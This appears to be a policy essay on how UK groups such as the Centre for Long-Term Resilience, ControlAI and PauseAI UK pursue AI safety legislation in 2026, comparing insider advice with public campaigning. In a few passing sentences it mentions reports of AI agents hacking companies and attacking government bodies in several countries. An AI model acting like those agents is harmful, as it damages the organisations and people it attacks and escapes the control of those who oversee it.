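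A week later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, took a firmer position. In a BBC interview on 6 December, he rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026), he reasoned that most frontier development happens in the United States and China and that a British law could restrict access to their technology. He argued that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass", as quoted in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026).

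In October, however, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even on which risks they should address. Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that ministers had proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Under this new clause, officials could inspect AI companies in any country and test their systems, largely at the government's own discretion. The clause is compatible with what Reynolds told the BBC, since a power to test a model when the government chooses is much lighter than a duty on every developer to submit to tests.

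The clause is the closest that current legislation comes to the powers the Centre proposed in September 2025. The Centre made its proposal a year before the clause, and both cover obtaining information from AI companies. The case that the Centre influenced the clause is otherwise weak, because no minister appears to have credited the Centre and many others also called for stronger oversight. The incident disclosure in Burnham's compact also resembles something the Centre has sought since at least 2024, but it is similarly hard to attribute to the Centre.

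Reynolds's argument is a more serious problem for the Centre than the delay. The Centre's strategy depends partly on the belief that larger countries will follow Britain's example in national policy. Burnham's plans for the G20 show that ministers still see Britain as a country that can bring others together. But judging by that interview, at least one senior minister does not believe Britain can lead by legislating first, and the Centre's most ambitious proposals need an Act of Parliament.

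## The case for and against working from the inside

An Act of Parliament needs ministers' support, and some campaigners doubt that private advice will ever win it. Political scientists have studied that disagreement for decades. In a 1978 working paper, Wyn Grant of the University of Warwick divided British pressure groups into insider groups, which officials accept as legitimate and consult regularly, and outsider groups, which cannot get that recognition or do not want it, and so depend on public pressure.

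Maloney, Jordan and McLaughlin argued in *Interest Groups and Public Policy* (1994) that the distinction between insider and outsider groups confuses a group's strategy, which the group chooses, with its status, which the government grants. A group may ask for meetings for years without getting one, while a group that marches through London may still be sent draft policies. They also separated consultation from bargaining. A doctors' association can bargain over a health reform because the reform will fail if doctors refuse to carry it out. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has no members whose cooperation the government needs, so officials can ask for its advice and then ignore it without consequence.

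Many groups use both methods. In *Interest Group Strategies* (2005), Binderkrantz surveyed Danish national interest groups and found no contradiction between seeking privileged access and pressuring politicians through the media and group members. In *Pressure Politics* (2004), Grant still saw some value in the distinction between insider and outsider groups, but he observed that traditional insiders in Britain were changing their strategies while direct action groups challenged them.

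The Centre works mostly as an insider. According to tutor2u's *Sunak (and Starmer) court the CBI* (2022), a teaching page on pressure groups, insiders write regular reports, give evidence to parliamentary committees and try to meet ministers and civil servants. The Centre does all of this and supplements it with articles and interviews. Its status is harder to judge. Officials consult it on a few specialist subjects, but nothing suggests they feel obliged to do so before they act.

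### Why an adviser would stay close to officials

The case for working from the inside begins with the details that officials settle when they draft a policy, such as which AI models the government will test, at what stage, and what a company must hand over. The public cannot easily form a view on such questions, but one well-informed person in a drafting meeting can sometimes settle them. *The invisible side of AI governance*, a 2026 forum post defending this kind of work, describes insiders as people who speak directly to whoever is in charge of AI in an administration, try to be useful to that person, and accept incremental improvements. The post draws on its author's experience at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation.

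Advice on how to word an AI bill is of little use, though, to a minister who does not want one. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese reported. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese interviewed, thought Narayan was overstating the law, and an adviser can correct a minister on that point.

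Defenders of insider work also argue that officials listen to people they trust. A civil servant with a day to prepare a paper cannot check every technical claim, and will call someone who has been right before. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026), by lgonza and a co-author, provides some of the best evidence for keeping an independent expert within reach, though it comes from supporters of a campaign group. They counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI in official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, 314 of them at DSIT. Industry voices at DSIT outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry organisations combined. If the few independent advisers gave up their access, ministers would hear even less from people outside industry.

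Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that trust is worth less when politicians no longer feel they need an expert. Policymakers now know the main arguments about AI, he wrote, so there is much less demand for a clever outsider with uncontroversial information. Advice has become closer to ordinary political advocacy, which needs allies and political capital. By contrast, Gabriel Alfour (2026) argued in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction. Alfour, who devised the strategy that the campaign group ControlAI follows, thinks think tanks should simply tell them instead of wasting time worrying about respectability. The two may be describing different people, since a DSIT official who works on AI knows far more about it than a typical backbench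 MP. If so, Leicht's criticism is more serious for the Centre, because it concerns the officials the Centre advises.

Jess Whittlestone of the Centre accepts that demand for its kind of advice rises and falls. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, she contrasted the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley with its successor in Paris in early 2025, the "AI Action Summit", where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She argued that there are still ways to keep safety policy on the table when interest is low. This is a good reason for patience, and an organisation with several years of funding can wait. But her argument does not cover how a government that has lost interest would regain it.

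The remaining premise is that an adviser who makes public attacks would lose that trust. This is plausible, because officials don't want to show a draft to someone who may publicly denounce it. But the evidence is thin. ControlAI calls publicly for a ban on superintelligence and has still briefed the Prime Minister's office. The Centre has publicly criticised gaps in the government's powers, and the AI Security Institute still funded some of its research. However, lgonza's figures show ControlAI with about one ministerial meeting and none at DSIT. That could be a result of its campaigning or of its decision to concentrate on Parliament. The premise is more convincing in a narrower form: an adviser can criticise AI companies freely and government policy politely, but cannot leak a draft or humiliate the people who shared it.

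### ControlAI and PauseAI UK

ControlAI's main method is close to the Centre's. Its staff meet politicians one at a time and explain the danger as they see it, but they mostly meet parliamentarians rather than officials, and they end by asking for a public commitment. According to lgonza and a co-author, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement by 5 May 2026, 93 of them in Parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings, and just under half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. In August 2026 ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page still gave the number as "over 125". Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declared, but the signatories' names are public, so anyone can check the total.

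It is easy to read too much into the signatures. The statement warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but it does not ask for a ban. ControlAI also drafted a bill that would impose one, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, an impressive list for an idea that had almost no support in Parliament two years earlier. The government refused to back the bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* pointed out that such bills rarely become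 law because Parliament gives them so little time.

PauseAI UK is closer to most people's idea of an outsider group. It wants a global pause in developing more powerful AI, under an international agency that would decide when work could safely resume. Its director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, 2026) that only two people came to its first protest, outside DeepMind's London office in 2023. About 300 people joined a march in February 2026 that it organised with Pull the Plug, a newer group concerned with the present harms of AI. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* (2026) called the turnout tiny compared with London's biggest protests, but far larger than the few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer.

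On 21 November 2026, PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the crowd at around 1,000, while the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, reported hundreds. Two weeks later, the climate group Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds more to central London to demand controls on AI and a halt to data centre expansion.

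PauseAI UK is best known for its protests, but it also does insider work. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 politicians, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the Institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Miller mentions this sequence in *One year of PauseAI UK*, his 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, but offers no evidence that the letter caused the change. The group also sent every MP a memo before a parliamentary debate on AI safety in December 2025. Miller believes that three MPs used the memo in their speeches, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled an amendment the group had proposed.

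### Can quiet advice create political will?

Campaigners think governments already have enough good proposals and lack the will to adopt them. The 2026 post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that people in AI governance should judge their work by the minds it changes, though its author admits to having "skin in this game". Michelle Hutchinson (2026) made a more personal version of the argument on the EA Forum, in *Possible mistake EAs are making and shout out to Pause AI UK*. She thought people in effective altruism were paying too little attention to politics. One of her reasons was that nobody can delegate certain tasks, such as voting or protesting, to a specialist organisation.

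Campaigners also suspect that advisers soften their message to keep access. *The invisible side of AI governance* defends insiders but largely concedes this. It describes insiders as cautious with their language, while outsiders are relatively free to say what they believe about extinction or the loss of control. *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025) called on researchers worried about catastrophe to state openly that a saner world would agree not to build such dangerous systems yet, though researchers may give up less than policy advisers do by speaking bluntly.

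The Centre's 2025 plan for AI emergencies shows some sign of accommodation, since it asks for less than its author would like. But he explained that compromise openly to a journalist rather than hiding his own view. Convincing evidence of softening would be an example of the Centre telling officials that a risk was smaller than its staff believed, and none has come to light. Campaigners face a similar temptation. Miller sees large short-term incentives to water down PauseAI's demands and is glad that its name commits it to a strong one.

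The evidence that protest creates political will is not much better than the evidence that private advice does. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI in September 2026, but Foot and Miller both linked the surge to reports of AI agents hacking companies and to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Miller expects AI progress to be the main driver of the group's growth, so his strategy is mainly to be ready to turn fear into action when it arises.

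The value of that readiness depends on events nobody can predict. Commenting on Miller's post, the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi estimated the chance that a million people march on Westminster after an AI disaster and force the prime minister to negotiate a pause. He gave a 50 per cent chance that protests keep doubling in size, 10 per cent that a suitable warning disaster occurs, and 10 per cent that the government responds as hoped, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. Miller put the chance of a warning disaster at about 30 per cent and replied that Trazzi should not have treated the disaster and the government's response as independent, because a disaster would make a response much more likely. Miller is right about the probability, but the organisation is small and still has a long way to go. He counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100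 who reliably turned up.

British climate politics offers a better precedent. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in May 2005 to demand a binding climate law, which no country then had. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008. Among the comparisons lgonza and the co-author make, the campaign is the clearest example of public pressure leading to the kind of law the Centre wants for AI. But Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, and most of the public already accepted that climate change was real. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote is a less encouraging precedent. Its volunteers collected 223,737 pledges from voters, but the campaign produced only about 10,000 emails to parliamentary candidates.

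In a postscript to *The invisible side of AI governance*, the CeSIA author concedes that outside pressure may have created the conditions that insiders then used. A commenter named Tom, who also works in French AI policy, argued for even more doubt about who had caused what. He added that the post underestimated how much more harm inexperienced people can do by playing a political game than by simply telling politicians what they think. That last criticism applies less to the Centre's founders, who had worked in government, than to technical researchers who take up lobbying.

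### Whom the inside track leaves out

Even if insider work is effective, it may give too much influence to a few like-minded people. Two days before the Bletchley Summit, an open letter to Sunak protested that the event had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The Trades Union Congress, which represents most British unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories were worried about existing harms, such as an algorithm dismissing a worker or a lender unfairly profiling an applicant. They objected to the agenda as well as the guest list, because a summit about future catastrophe had less reason to include trade unionists than one about work.

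The Centre had helped promote that agenda, but it had not asked for that guest list. Whittlestone explained on the Centre's website that she wanted civil society involved early because she expected governments and companies to reach many of the real agreements before the summit began. She had also encouraged officials to bring in experts on AI ethics, according to TIME, and told the magazine that attention to extreme risks had perhaps "gone too far" while inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting too little. Her requests show that the Centre did not want to shut others out, but they also show the limits of its position, because the government held a narrow summit even after a trusted adviser asked it to include more people.

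In 2023, Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* made the sharper accusation that private interests and followers of effective altruism might have undue influence over the taskforce. The investigation, by a journalistic non-profit called The Citizens, named Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair; Matt Clifford, whose company had received investment from the founders of DeepMind; Yoshua Bengio, whose research institute had received money from Google; and the researchers David Krueger and Paul Christiano, who had ties to effective altruist funders. It did not name the Centre. DSIT did not answer questions about how it handled conflicts of interest.

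Of these two suspicions, the one about effective altruism fits the Centre better than the one about industry influence. No AI company appears among its known donors, and TIME reported that Whittlestone hoped to take extreme risks seriously without the conflicts of interest that come with a job in the industry. She had worked with leading AI companies on safety policy, but any adviser on the subject needs such contact. The worry about effective altruism is harder to dismiss, since the movement's funders support the Centre and the taskforce recruited from it. Still, Byline Times documented relationships but did not identify a decision that they had changed. Its reporting is a reasonable argument for publishing the interests of outside advisers, but weak evidence that a network captured the policy.

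### Do radicals help moderates?

Some people hope that the two approaches help each other. Ministers who refuse campaigners' demands for a ban might turn to a moderate adviser for a smaller measure. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect can also be negative if radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. In each experiment, all participants read the same description of a moderate group, but the researchers varied how radical another group in the same movement was. Support for the moderates rose when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates then looked less radical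 by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a group that wanted to end new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify with and support Friends of the Earth more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but support for climate policies did not measurably change. The study had no comparison group of people who had not been exposed to the protests, and a United Nations climate conference was taking place that week, so other news may explain part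 of the small rise in support for Friends of the Earth.

Neither result transfers easily to AI policy. ControlAI and PauseAI UK make a radical demand but use mild tactics, and in the experiments moderates benefited from radical tactics rather than radical demands. The American debate has already involved violence. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described a later attack that AI safety groups condemned and some opponents of AI celebrated. The second article traces the attacker's motives to writings that shaped much of the AI safety field. A minister who noticed that connection might trust a moderate adviser less, because the adviser warns of the same catastrophe.

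The studies also did not test how officials and politicians respond, and the Centre depends on the confidence of perhaps a few hundred of them. Friends of the Earth is a household name that benefits directly from public sympathy, but few voters have heard of the Centre.

Events in autumn 2026 fit the theory but don't confirm it. In September the government refused to back Sobel's ban. In October ministers tabled their much milder clause on inspecting AI companies, as part of the cyber security bill. Sobel had tried to amend the same bill in March, with ControlAI's help, to let the government shut down AI systems in an emergency. The campaign may have made an inspection power look moderate, and some of the clause's content may have come from the Centre's proposals the year before. But Breese also described reports from those weeks of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the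 United States and Canada, and these reports alone could have persuaded ministers.
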